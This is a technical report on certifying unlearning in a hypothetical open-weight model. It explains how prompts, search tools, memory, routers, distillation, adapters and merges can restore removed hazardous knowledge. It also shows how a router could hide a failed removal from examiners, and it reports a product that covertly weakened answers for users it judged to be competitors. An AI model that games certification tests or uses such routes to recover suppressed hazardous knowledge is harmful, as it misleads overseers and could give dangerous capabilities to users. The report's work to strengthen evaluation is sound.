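Because Tern-7B's weights are public, anyone can round them to 4 bits. The examiner should therefore include 4-bit rounding among the recovery tests even if the owner supports only the 16-bit version. If the 4-bit version regains the knowledge, the 16-bit weights still contained it, and neither version should receive a certificate.

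The examiner can test sampling settings in advance in the same way, if the tests cover the whole range that the service allows. Testing only the most random setting isn't enough, because answers at very high temperatures may become incoherent before they reveal anything, and the bus-route leaks appeared at a temperature of 0.2. The examiner would test greedy decoding and several temperatures, with many samples per question, and record the highest leakage. A new default within the tested range would then need no further test.

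Inference software and chips are harder to cover because results can depend on the combination of software version, chip and batch size. The numerical differences are usually much smaller than a 4-bit step, so they are unlikely to restore knowledge in a model that passes comfortably at 4 bits. That is an inference from the size of the errors, and it doesn't cover faulty software, such as the token-selection fault at Anthropic in 2025. Even ExecCert's guarantee excludes calculations that add numbers at mixed precision, which are common on AI chips. After a major software or hardware change, the host should at least repeat the forget-set questions on the new system, using its users' sampling settings.

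## Unchanged weights in a changed system

A host can change what users learn about virology from Tern-7B without editing the weight file, by connecting a search tool or switching off a filter. The examiner therefore has to decide whether to certify the weights alone or the whole served system.

Some components around the weights can supply knowledge that the model lacks, and some can reveal knowledge that unlearning only suppressed. A component can also hide a failed removal, so that the model passes a test it should have failed.

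| Component | Can it supply removed knowledge? | Can it reveal suppressed knowledge? | Can it hide a failed removal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Only if its text contains the knowledge | Yes, through helpful wording | Yes, by telling the model to refuse |
| Retrieval index | Yes, if it holds relevant documents | Yes, through related passages | Sometimes, if the passages confuse the model |
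| Web search | Yes, anything it can find online | Yes, through related pages | Sometimes, if the tool works badly |
| Other tools | Yes, if they reach a database or another model | Yes, through partial results | Rarely |
| Long-term memory | Yes, from earlier conversations | Yes, through related records | Rarely |
| Input and output filters | No | Yes, when the host loosens or removes them | Yes, by blocking the answers |
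| Routing | Yes, by passing questions to a model that has it | Yes, when it stops diverting questions | Yes, by sending test questions to a model that never had it |

Researchers have tested only some of these effects. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports recovering some supposedly unlearned knowledge by changing only the prompt. Those prompts were meant to recover knowledge, so an ordinary edit to a system prompt is much less likely to do so.

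### Putting knowledge back through the prompt

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that unlearning can't control what a capable model does, however well it works. They separate basic facts from the concepts that a model can build out of them. In their example, a cat is something with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. A developer can remove the concept of a tiger completely, but the model still needs "big" and "striped" to recognise zebras. A user who describes a tiger in the prompt can then get the model to reason about tigers again. If $M$ is the original model, $\hat M$ the unlearned one and $\hat X$ the removed material, the claim is that for some prompt

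$$M(\hat X) \approx \hat M(\text{prompt} + \hat X)$$

The argument also applies to a model that never saw the material, so a better unlearning method wouldn't help. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who want to prevent a harmful use must also filter prompts and answers. They expect filters to have limits too, partly because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context. They don't cover unlearning for privacy, and they report no measurements.

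This matters more in practice when the user has to supply less. Describing a tiger takes one sentence, but someone who has to explain a laboratory method to the model in detail must already know it, and so gains little from the answer. A search tool makes the problem more serious because the user no longer has to provide the missing text.

### Unlearned models with search and memory

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, tested this on facts about 100 famous people and on the Harry Potter novels. They unlearned the material and then gave the models tools such as web search and document retrieval. The table shows their results for negative preference optimization, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how much of the correct answer the model gives:

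| Material and model | Original, no tools | Original, with tools | Unlearned, no tools | Unlearned, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous people, Qwen-3-4B | 57.7 | 74.6 | 44.6 | 68.6 |
| Harry Potter, Qwen-3-4B | 37.9 | 43.3 | 9.7 | 29.8 |
| Harry Potter, Qwen-2.5-7B | 17.7 | 34.9 | 10.0 | 32.9 |

The unlearned model with tools did better on the famous people than the original did without tools. Qwen-2.5-7B with tools scored nearly the same on the novels before and after unlearning. Unlearned models also generally called tools more often on questions about the removed material, presumably because they could no longer answer directly.

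The experiment doesn't show how much of the rise came from the documents and how much from suppressed knowledge that the documents helped bring out. To separate the two, an examiner would give the same tools to a comparison model that never had the knowledge. The examiner could also give both models passages on the same subject with the answers removed. If the unlearned model still improved and the comparison model didn't, the knowledge was probably still in the unlearned model's weights.

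*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that search had the opposite effect. The researchers used three unlearning methods to remove ten of TOFU's invented authors from two models with 8 billion parameters each, then let the models search a fixed local collection of author profiles. With search, the average score for the forgotten authors fell from 29.7 to 12.9, but the score for the retained authors also fell, from 34.9 to 17.3. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, returned empty answers to between 24% and 58% of the questions.

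The low forget score is therefore poor evidence of forgetting. If an examiner tested a service while its search tool was broken, the owner could later repair the tool and raise the score without changing the weights. Asking about retained material in the same test would expose the fault.

Lin, Xu and colleagues also gave the models a long-term memory, which raised the forget score in five of six cases. The score for Qwen3-8B, unlearned with a method called KL minimization, rose from 16.8 to 30.1. With both memory and search, it reached 36.9. KL minimization then had the highest forget score of the three methods, although it had the lowest when the model used only its weights.

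The paper attributes the rise to memory restoring access to the removed answers, but one of its figure captions states that neither the memory nor the profile collection contained any record of the forgotten authors. If so, records about other authors may have cued knowledge left in the weights, or just shown the model how to word its answers, which a word-overlap score would reward. The original models never had the memory, so there is no baseline to distinguish these explanations. Either way, the ranking of the methods changed, and a certifier can't predict the system's result from a test of the weights alone.

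### Whether reading a document counts as having the knowledge

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* are a useful test case because they never learned the material. O'Brien and colleagues generated 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. The closed-book version included only the question, and the open-book version also included the abstract. The filtered models performed well on the open-book version.

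Shumailov and colleagues count anything available to a model as its knowledge, including retrieved text, so these models have the knowledge once the abstract is in their context. They don't have it under the usual definition of unlearning, which compares them with a model that was never trained on the data, because that model could also answer from the abstract. If a model can no longer give the answer when the abstract is removed, the answer came from the abstract.

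The open-book result is also less alarming than it sounds. O'Brien and colleagues asked for questions that would be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract, so a high score mainly shows that the model can understand the abstract. They note that search probably gives limited extra help to a malicious user, who could use the same search tool directly. But a model might find, combine and explain papers that a novice couldn't use alone. The open-book test didn't measure this ability, which matters most for hazardous knowledge.

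In privacy and copyright cases, users often want the model to read a document they supply. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, give the example of someone who wants a model to forget their personal records but still wants to paste them into a prompt and ask about them. They tested six unlearning methods on TOFU with the correct answer included in the prompt. On the small model Gemma-2B-IT, performance fell by 15.5% to 100% compared with the original model. After unlearning with RMU, a model answered one question with a long string of "den".

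Peng and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that rewards the model for matching the original model's answers when the prompt contains the removed fact. Across three methods, the average score for using supplied facts (1 is perfect) rose from 0.54 to 0.98 on Gemma-2B-IT and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Qwen3-8B. Scores without the supplied facts changed by 2 or 3 points on average. A model can therefore stop recalling a fact and still use it when someone provides it, at least when the facts are about invented authors.

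Whether a model should fail to answer even when given the relevant information depends on the purpose of the removal. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a method that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text. It stopped a model answering biology questions even in an open-book test, where the prompt included the relevant abstract, and they count this as protection. Peng and colleagues treat the same kind of failure as damage. The protection is also fragile, since none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning combined with the open-book test.

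A certificate can avoid disputes over whether a model "has" the removed knowledge by stating which sources of answers it covers. "The model doesn't answer these questions from its weights" and "users of this service can't get these answers" are different claims, and an examiner can test both.

Some developers try to close the gap by training the model not to use its tools for removed material. Chen, Liu and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning. On questions about forgotten material, the model earned 1 point for refusing safely, lost half a point for searching for the answer and finding nothing, and lost 2 points for revealing the answer. With tools, the score on the famous people fell from 68.6 to 47.5, and on Harry Potter from 29.8 to 15.8 for Qwen-3-4B. The Harry Potter score was still above the 9.7 that the model scored without tools.

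This training teaches the model to avoid an answer that it could still find, so a certifier should treat the result as suppression. The training also produces new weights, which need their own test. Chen, Liu and colleagues are concerned with material that the provider must not disclose at all, when it can't control which tools other companies attach. They don't regard every answer from a cited source as an unlearning failure.

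### Copies in indexes and memories

The system around a model can also keep data that the owner has removed from the weights. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), describes how a retrieval system may split a document into pieces, convert each piece to a vector, store the vectors in an index and keep recent results in a cache. Deleting the document can leave copies at each later stage. For example, an old address may pass from a customer record into a profile summary and then into a cached answer.

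The survey describes an audit of this problem in agents with long-term memory. The researchers inserted invented secrets into 50 conversation histories, deleted the original records and tried to extract the secrets. While summaries of the conversations remained, the leakage score was 0.20 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.22 for GPT-4o-mini. Rewriting the summaries lowered the scores to 0.11 and 0.10. Only a complete purge, or replacing the secrets with a marker wherever they appeared, brought them to zero.

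Clearing the memory doesn't clear the weights either. In another experiment the survey describes, researchers removed medical questions from both a model and its memory. Searches of the memory then returned none of the deleted items, so an examiner who inspected only the memory would have passed the system. But the model still answered 73% of the questions correctly.

For a personal-data certificate, the examiner would have to check every place the operator keeps a copy. Such a clean-up is hardly possible for Tern-7B's virology certificate, because the papers are public and a search tool can find them again.

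### Filters and routers

Filters, which block or replace some prompts or answers, and routers, which select the model that answers a request, can greatly change a system's answers without changing its weights. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two products, launched in June 2026, that use the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, passes queries on some topics to the older Opus 4.8, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, has some of these safeguards lifted. A certificate for the weights would apply equally to both products, although they might answer a question about a software vulnerability very differently.

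Users may not be able to see such differences. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* describes another safeguard in Fable 5, which made the model less useful to anyone it detected building a competing frontier model, without notifying them. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the blogger paddo (2026), reports that many users believed Fable 5 had become weaker in July, until an outside benchmark traced the change to a classifier that sent the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. The post also claims that in Anthropic's attack tests on the successor, Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. This account is secondhand, but it is a good reason for an examiner to test every model that a router can reach.

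A router can also make a failed removal look successful. Suppose Tern-7B's owner never unlearned anything, so the model still scores 61% on the virology questions. A router recognises 95% of those questions and sends them to a small model that knows no virology and guesses. The service would score

$$0.95 \times 25\% + 0.05 \times 61\% \approx 26.8\%$$

which is close to the certified model's 26% and under the 30% limit. An ordinary blocking filter is easier to notice. If it blocked 90% of the questions and the examiner marked the refusals as wrong, the score would be about 6%, far below what guessing would achieve.

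The examiner can avoid both problems by testing the weights directly, with no filter or router. If the owner doesn't allow that, the result applies only to the service as it was configured on the day of the test.

### Weights or system

A certificate for the weights alone is precise and portable. Anyone who downloads Tern-7B can check the file's hash, and editing the prompt doesn't affect the certificate. It also covers the part of the system that the examiner can test most thoroughly, including by fine-tuning. Its weakness is that hardly anyone uses the weights on their own. The results of Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest that users of an unlearned model with a search tool can get most of the answers the original model would have given.

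A system certificate covers whether the service will give out the information, which is what users want to know. It also gives the owner credit for a good filter, which a weights certificate doesn't cover. But it applies to one configuration at one host. Anthropic changed the defaults, session handling and system prompt of Claude Code within about six weeks in 2026, and each change would have needed its own assessment. Security certifiers face the same difficulty when they draw a boundary around the product they are evaluating.

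A system certificate alone would also be misleading about removal, because an owner could earn one by adding a strict filter and leaving the weights unmodified. The filter might protect users of a closed service, but it would be access control, and it would stop working as soon as someone obtained the weights or got past it.

### Three changes to Tern-7B's service

Suppose Tern-7B has both kinds of certificate and its weights never change.

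The owner first edits the system prompt, replacing "Answer formally" with "Be friendly and explain your reasoning". The weights certificate is unaffected. The edit contains no virology, but if the removal only suppressed the knowledge, the new wording could bring some of it out. It could also cause errors in the marking software. The owner can repeat the 1,000 questions with the new prompt before releasing it, and if the score stays under 30%, the system certificate carries over without a gap.

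The owner then switches on web search. The weights certificate still stands, but the system certificate should stop applying at once because the service can now find the papers that the questions come from. If the service scores 72% with search, and a comparison model that never learned virology scores 70% with the same tool, search supplied almost all the answers.

If the comparison model scored only 50%, the examiner should reopen the weights certificate too, because something in Tern-7B's weights probably helped. The comparison works only if both models are equally good at using documents. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that unlearning may have made Tern-7B worse at using documents on virology, which would hide some of the difference between the models' scores. The owner could also limit the search tool to sources without hazardous virology and apply again. O'Brien and colleagues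 suggest giving only trusted users access to databases of sensitive knowledge. If the owner did this, the system certificate would cover only the public version.

Finally, the owner removes an output filter because it blocks too many ordinary medical answers. The examiner ran the system tests with the filter on, so they provide no evidence about the unfiltered service. The system certificate is suspended until the service is retested. The weights certificate remains valid because the examiner ran the virology questions and the recovery test directly on the weights file. If the examiner had tested only the filtered service, the owner would now have no valid evidence.

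### Two claims with separate triggers

These cases favour a certificate in two parts. The *weights claim* would specify the file's hash, the forget set and the recovery tests, and only a new weight file or new evidence about the old one would call it into question. The *system claim* would specify the same hash, the system prompt, the search collection, the tools, the memory policy, the filters and every model the router can reach, and a change to any of these would call it into question. Adding a source of knowledge or loosening a filter would suspend the system claim immediately, while a change of wording would only require repeating the questions.

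Lin, Xu and colleagues offer a suitable measure for the system claim. They define the recoverability of removed knowledge from a system $\mathcal{A}$ as

$$\mathrm{Rec}_f(\mathcal{A}) = \sup_{c,\,\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[S_f\right]$$

where $c$ is a way of using the system (with memory, for instance, or with search), $\alpha$ is a strategy for asking, and $S_f$ scores how much of the removed knowledge comes out, averaged over the forget-set questions $x$. The supremum picks out the worst case, so a leak through search can't disappear into an average with safer routes. A real test covers only the routes and strategies that the examiner tries, and the true worst case may be higher.

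Xu and colleagues add a rule that would stop owners from narrowing the claim to fit the results. If the original request covers a component, the owner can't turn the result into a pass by leaving that component out because it failed or because nobody could test it. They also recommend reporting separately how many routes the examiner tested and how many passed. If Tern-7B's service had eight routes and the examiner tested six, of which five passed, the certificate would report that 75% of the eight were tested and 62.5% passed, and the system claim would fail. These percentages depend on how the examiner divides the service into routes, so the certificate should also list the routes.

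The system claim would be hard to maintain. The owner would have to show the examiner its prompts and filter rules, which many companies keep secret, and report every edit. Each hosting company would need its own system claim, and someone who runs Tern-7B on a private computer would have none. Long-term memory gives each user a slightly different system, so the examiner could test only a sample of memories. Web pages change without any action by the owner, so a system claim that includes open web search would need an expiry date.

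Frequent re-tests would also occasionally fail an honest owner. If Tern-7B's true score stayed at 26% and the owner edited the prompt every week and ran a fresh, independent test after each edit, the chance of at least one false failure in a year would be roughly one in ten. A second test after each failure would identify most of the false ones, provided that the certificate set the rule for repeat tests in advance.

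Users may also overlook the difference between the two claims. An owner could advertise the weights claim on the page of a chat service with web search, and most visitors would assume it covered the service. The certifier would have to forbid that, or require the owner to state beside the weights claim that the system claim is missing or suspended.

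## Models distilled from an unlearned teacher

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to make smaller models that cost less to run. The student has its own weights, so an unlearned teacher's certificate doesn't cover it. But a student that starts from random weights may contain less of the removed knowledge than its teacher does.

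Distillation adjusts the student until its probabilities for the next token match the teacher's at every position in a text, usually by minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{v} p_T(v \mid y_{<n})\,\log\frac{p_T(v \mid y_{<n})}{p_S(v \mid y_{<n})}$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for token $v$ after the text $y_{<n}$, and $N$ is the number of positions. The loss is zero when the two models agree exactly. In a simpler variant, the developer fine-tunes the student on text that the teacher wrote, without the probabilities.

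In both variants, the teacher's weights and internal states affect the student only through the teacher's outputs. If unlearning has hidden a fact so well that it never influences those outputs, a student that starts from random weights cannot learn it.

### Same answers, different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this on two small models. One, with 100 million parameters, knew English and Korean, and they wanted to remove the Korean. The other, with 300 million parameters, could do arithmetic, and they wanted to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. For each, they also trained a comparison model without the unwanted material.

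In their first experiment, the researchers distilled the comparison model into two students without using any unlearning method. One student started from random weights and the other from the model with the unwanted knowledge. Both came to match their teacher's outputs almost perfectly, so an evaluator could hardly have told them apart by questioning alone. The researchers then trained all three models on the unwanted material for 500 steps. The student that started from random weights relearned it about as slowly as the comparison model, but the other student relearned it quickly.

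In the second experiment, Lee and colleagues unlearned the original models with three methods and distilled each unlearned model into a fresh model of the same design. The distillation text still included the unwanted material, but the students learned to match their teachers' predictions for it instead of the actual next words. The students relearned the material much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as slowly as the comparison model. The test was demanding because the researchers tried ten learning rates and reported the one that recovered the most at each point.

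The result also depended on the teacher. After unlearning with RMU, the arithmetic teacher still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems and only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the best teacher. Its student resisted relearning less well than the other students. Unlearning too aggressively also harms the student, because the student inherits the teacher's damage. When *DUET* (2026) distilled a model that gradient ascent had broken, the student forgot poorly and lost much of its general knowledge.

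### UNDO and its cost

Training a student from random weights costs roughly as much as training a new model. Lee and colleagues therefore propose a cheaper variant, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages the unlearned model only partly and then repairs it by distillation. The student's starting weights are

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

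where $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ holds the unlearned model's weights, $N$ is random noise of the kind used to start a new model, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the student starts from scratch. Distillation continues until the student regains 95% of the teacher's performance on retained material or has gone through the training data once.

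To measure robustness, the researchers compare performance $P$ on the removed material after a relearning attack:

$$R = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

The "filtered" model is the comparison model trained without the material. If relearning brought the unlearned model to 80% on multiplication, the filtered model to 50% and the UNDO model to 65%, $R$ would be 0.5.

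At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model's robustness with 60–80% of the compute. In response to the team's Alignment Forum post, also titled *distillation robustifies unlearning*, the safety researcher Fabien Roger called it "brutally expensive" to use about 30% of the original training compute for a robustness of 0.5. He had hoped for near-complete robustness at 1%.

The compute required may be higher than 60–80%, because Lee and colleagues count training steps and leave out the work of running the teacher. A forward pass takes about a third of the compute of a training step, so a teacher of the same size would raise the range to about 80–107%. UNDO more clearly reduces labelling. It needed labels for only about 0.01% of the training data, while filtering requires someone to classify all of it.

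UNDO uses 60–80% of the original compute, about twice the European Commission's one-third threshold. The rule would therefore flag a procedure that makes the removal more durable but miss a 200-step fine-tune that could reverse it.

Evidence on hazardous knowledge is more limited. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open 2-billion-parameter model, and tested the resulting model on the biology and cybersecurity questions of the WMDP benchmark. UNDO made the removal harder to reverse in every case. However, scores on MMLU, a test of general ability, fell by an average of 4.88 points, and other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and ability.

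The setting was also mild, with $\alpha = 0.25$ and no noise, so the student began with every weight at three-quarters of its old value. Stronger settings damaged the model more than the available training could repair. MMLU accuracy recovered to 49% at $\alpha = 0.25$, 37% at $0.35$ and 25% (chance level) at $0.6$, compared with 55% for the original model. Lee and colleagues attribute the incomplete recovery to the short distillation run, which used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the amount in Gemma's original training. A company with more compute might do better, but there appears to be no published replication on a larger model. The experiments with fully random starting weights covered only Korean and arithmetic, in models far smaller than Tern-7B.

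### Knowledge from other sources

To save money, a developer may build a good small model from an existing one instead of starting from random weights. Suppose Tern-7B's owner takes a published 2-billion-parameter model that already contains some virology knowledge and trains it to imitate Tern-7B. The student may learn to give the teacher's poor answers while that knowledge remains in its weights. The same could happen if the owner makes the student by deleting layers from the original Tern-7B.

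Some developers add the ordinary training loss to distillation, so the student also learns to predict the actual next word in the text. Any virology papers in the distillation text would then teach it virology directly, even if the teacher's predictions for them were useless. Later training on other data could also add the knowledge.

Filtering the distillation text can't replace unlearning the teacher, because the teacher's probabilities contain information that the text doesn't. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* gives the example of a company with data centres in two places, one of them secret. A developer removes every sentence about the secret location but leaves a harmless sentence about the other one. When predicting the place name in that sentence, a teacher that knows both locations gives both a high probability, so a student trained to match those probabilities learns the secret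 too.

*Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025) tests distillation on random data, where a model can only memorise the answers. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for some items could partly answer others they had never received, and in some cases answered them perfectly. This happened because enough probabilities let the student reproduce the teacher's whole input-output behaviour. A perfect copy of a well-unlearned teacher would also fail on the removed material, so the main danger is a teacher that still reveals the knowledge in some of its outputs.

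Exact passages seem to pass less easily from teacher to student. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that a student had memorised only 18 (0.9%) of the 1,955 examples that its teacher had memorised and an ordinarily trained baseline had not. But the paper cites earlier work on machine translation in which students typically inherited what the teacher had memorised, so a certifier can't rely on the low figure.

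A mathematical guarantee about training data also covers the student, as it does after other post-processing, as long as neither the student's starting weights nor its training text depends on the removed data.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud, who also worked on UNDO, and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell a teacher that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers, then fine-tune a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers "cat".

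Cloud and colleagues explain this by the similarity of the two models' starting weights. A simplified version of the argument uses squared error in place of KL divergence. Let $d$ be the teacher's weights minus the student's, and let $J$ describe how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If $d$ is small, the outputs differ by about $Jd$, and a training step of size $\eta$ moves the student by $\eta J^{T}Jd$. The overlap between this movement and the direction of the teacher is

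$$d^{T}\left(\eta J^{T}Jd\right) = \eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the training text is about. The argument says nothing about two models whose weights are far apart.

Researchers disagree about whether the models must start from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found weaker transfer without this condition. They compared students trained on a biased teacher's numbers with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers, and counted the runs in which a student's probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal exceeded that of every control:

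| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

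The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that had also damaged the student's language ability.

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of a LoRA add-on, although Tang and colleagues did produce it with full fine-tuning in a model with 160 million parameters. It also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. An examiner should therefore test a student both with the system prompt used in its distillation and with none.

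A preference for wolves is very different from knowledge of virology. The student already knows what a wolf is, and the training only makes one familiar answer more likely. Lists of numbers could hardly teach a model the steps of a laboratory method it had never learned. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) suggests that some ability may also transfer to the student, since its distilled students beat matched controls on a programming test by 4.8 points on average. This gain is modest and doesn't show that specific facts transferred.

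Suppressed knowledge is a more plausible risk, because the student already has the facts and training only has to make it express them. Tern-7B's owner might use the original model, from before unlearning, to write harmless medical conversations and then fine-tune the certified model on them. Unlearning usually changes the weights only slightly, so the two models would have similar weights, and the argument above implies that training would move the certified model towards the original, even though a search of the conversations for virology would find nothing. None of these studies tested whether such training restores unlearned facts, so this remains a hypothesis, but it is a good reason for the examiner to ask which model wrote any synthetic training data.

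### Extending a certificate to a student

Before extending Tern-7B's certificate to a student, the examiner needs to know what weights the student started from. The owner should supply those weights or the random seed used to generate them, along with the training log. If the student has the same architecture as the teacher, the examiner can also compare the two models' weights. A student trained from random weights should show almost no correlation with the teacher, while an UNDO student with a low $\alpha$ would probably still show a clear correlation.

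The examiner also needs the teacher's hash, to confirm that the teacher was the certified checkpoint and not the original model. The owner should disclose the distillation text, the loss and any training that followed. These records can disqualify a student, for example if it started from a model that still had virology knowledge. But they can't establish that the student inherited the removal, because the supporting experiments are small and some teachers leaked the removed knowledge.

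The student therefore needs its own recovery test. A student with 1 billion parameters might stay below Tern-7B's 30% limit only because small models learn less from 500 steps, so that limit may be too lenient. As before, a fair test compares the student with a model of the same size that never had the knowledge.

The relearning test takes little time compared with distillation. In the Gemma experiments, an UNDO run took about seven hours on one chip, and a relearning run with a few evaluations took about eight minutes. A thorough examiner would repeat the relearning run with several datasets and learning rates. Even a student trained from random weights should pass this test before the certificate extends to it. The owner can provide the records and weights for its own students, but usually not for a student that a stranger trains on Tern-7B's published answers.

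## Who answers for fine-tunes, adapters and merges of open-weight models

Anyone can also modify Tern-7B itself, because its owner has published the weights. Once someone has downloaded the file, the owner can't recall it or see what happens to it. Adapters and merges usually take less compute than full fine-tuning, and a merge needs no training.

### How an adapter restores knowledge

The LoRA add-on is the most common kind of adapter. It adds the product of two narrow matrices to a frozen weight matrix $W$:

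$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. The rank $r$ is small, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the addition. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the adapter has 131,072 weights, less than 1% of the matrix's 16.8 million. People therefore publish adapters as separate files, and the user's software adds them to the model when the model loads.

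A certificate that identifies the weights by a hash doesn't reveal whether an adapter is loaded. Loading one leaves Tern-7B's file unchanged, so the hash still matches, but the user is talking to a model that no examiner has tested. A host that attests to the weights would have to include every adapter in the evidence.

An adapter can restore knowledge through ordinary training, as Dang and colleagues' did after five passages, or without any training. If the owner unlearned the virology with a LoRA update, an adapter containing the negated update restores the original weights exactly, apart from rounding. If the owner used another method but the original weights are public, anyone can subtract the unlearned weights from the originals and compress the difference into an adapter. This reverses the approach of McKinney and colleagues, who re-apply the unlearning difference to repair fine-tuned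 models.

Someone who has the original weights already has the virology knowledge, so such an adapter gives its maker nothing new. The danger is to downstream users, who might download it as a "biology improvement" and assume the resulting model is still certified.

Users can also load several adapters at once. Two adapters that each leave Tern-7B's score under its 30% limit may together push it over, because the score doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to the changes in the model's weights. Ten published adapters allow 1,023 combinations, too many for an examiner to test.

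### Merging as a weighted average

A merge combines the weights of models with the same architecture. The plain case averages the certified Tern-7B with its original:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{original}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}$$

Let $u = \theta_{\text{unlearned}} - \theta_{\text{original}}$ be the unlearning update. Averaging the two models with weight $\lambda$ on the original gives $\theta_{\text{original}} + (1-\lambda)u$, so an equal average keeps half the update.

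More often the other parent would be a sibling, such as a programming assistant that someone fine-tuned from Tern-7B before the unlearning. If $s$ is the change from that fine-tuning, the merge gives

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{original}} + (1-\lambda)u + \lambda s$$

and the unlearning shrinks by the same factor.

| Merge | Share of the unlearning update that remains |
|---|---|
| 90% certified model, 10% original | 90% |
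| Equal average of the certified model and a sibling from before unlearning | 50% |
| Equal average of the certified model and two such siblings | 33% |
| Equal average of the certified model and a fine-tune of it | 100% |

In the last row, both parents contain the full update. The merge doesn't dilute it, though the fine-tuning may already have restored some knowledge.

If Tern-7B's score changed linearly between the original's 61% and the certified model's 26%, an equal average of the two models would score 43.5%, and any merge with more than about 11% of the original would exceed the 30% limit. Real scores may not change linearly, and an equal average, which keeps half the update, might preserve nearly all of the forgetting or almost none of it.

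*Fuse to Forget* (2023) examined merging by averaging models that had learned shortcuts, simple cues that give away an answer. The merged models kept what their parents had in common and tended to lose shortcuts that only one parent had learned. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) describes the same pattern.

The implication for Tern-7B depends on whether unlearning removed the virology knowledge or only suppressed it. If it was removed, only the sibling has that knowledge, and averaging should weaken it. If it was suppressed, both parents have the knowledge but only one has the suppression, so averaging should weaken the suppression. Most unlearning methods seem to suppress knowledge, so a merge will probably restore at least part of it.

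People already merge models to recover lost abilities. *Model Merging* (2026) describes averaging a fine-tuned model with its base model to restore general skills, such as instruction-following that was weakened by training on animal sounds. Someone who found Tern-7B weak in ordinary medical biology might average it with the original for the same innocent reason.

*MergeBench* (2025) found that merged models retain more of the base model's knowledge when the merge scales down the changes from fine-tuning. That is normally an advantage, but if the base is the original Tern-7B and the certified model is merged into it, the merge also scales down the unlearning.

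Averaging weights doesn't always restore what a model has lost. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports that merging the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 base model with its programming version did not reduce forgetting. The paper suggests that the two sets of weights were further apart than is usual in merges. Unlearning tends to move the weights only slightly, so distance probably wouldn't keep Tern-7B from regaining removed knowledge in a merge.

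There appears to be no published test of the plain case, in which researchers merge an unlearned language model with its original and measure how much knowledge returns. The nearest experiments use merging as a tool for unlearning:

- *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* (2025) merged image-recognition models that had each forgotten one class, such as ships or aeroplanes. The merged model had forgotten both. The method also uses merging to restore general ability while keeping the target forgotten, so a merge doesn't have to undo unlearning.
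- *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) combined two complementary models and reports a good balance between forgetting and retained knowledge.
- *Hierarchical Federated Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) merged unlearning adapters with retention adapters and found that two standard merging methods were not good enough alone.
- *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning* (2026) merges adapters from separate removal requests and has to account for how the requests affect each other.

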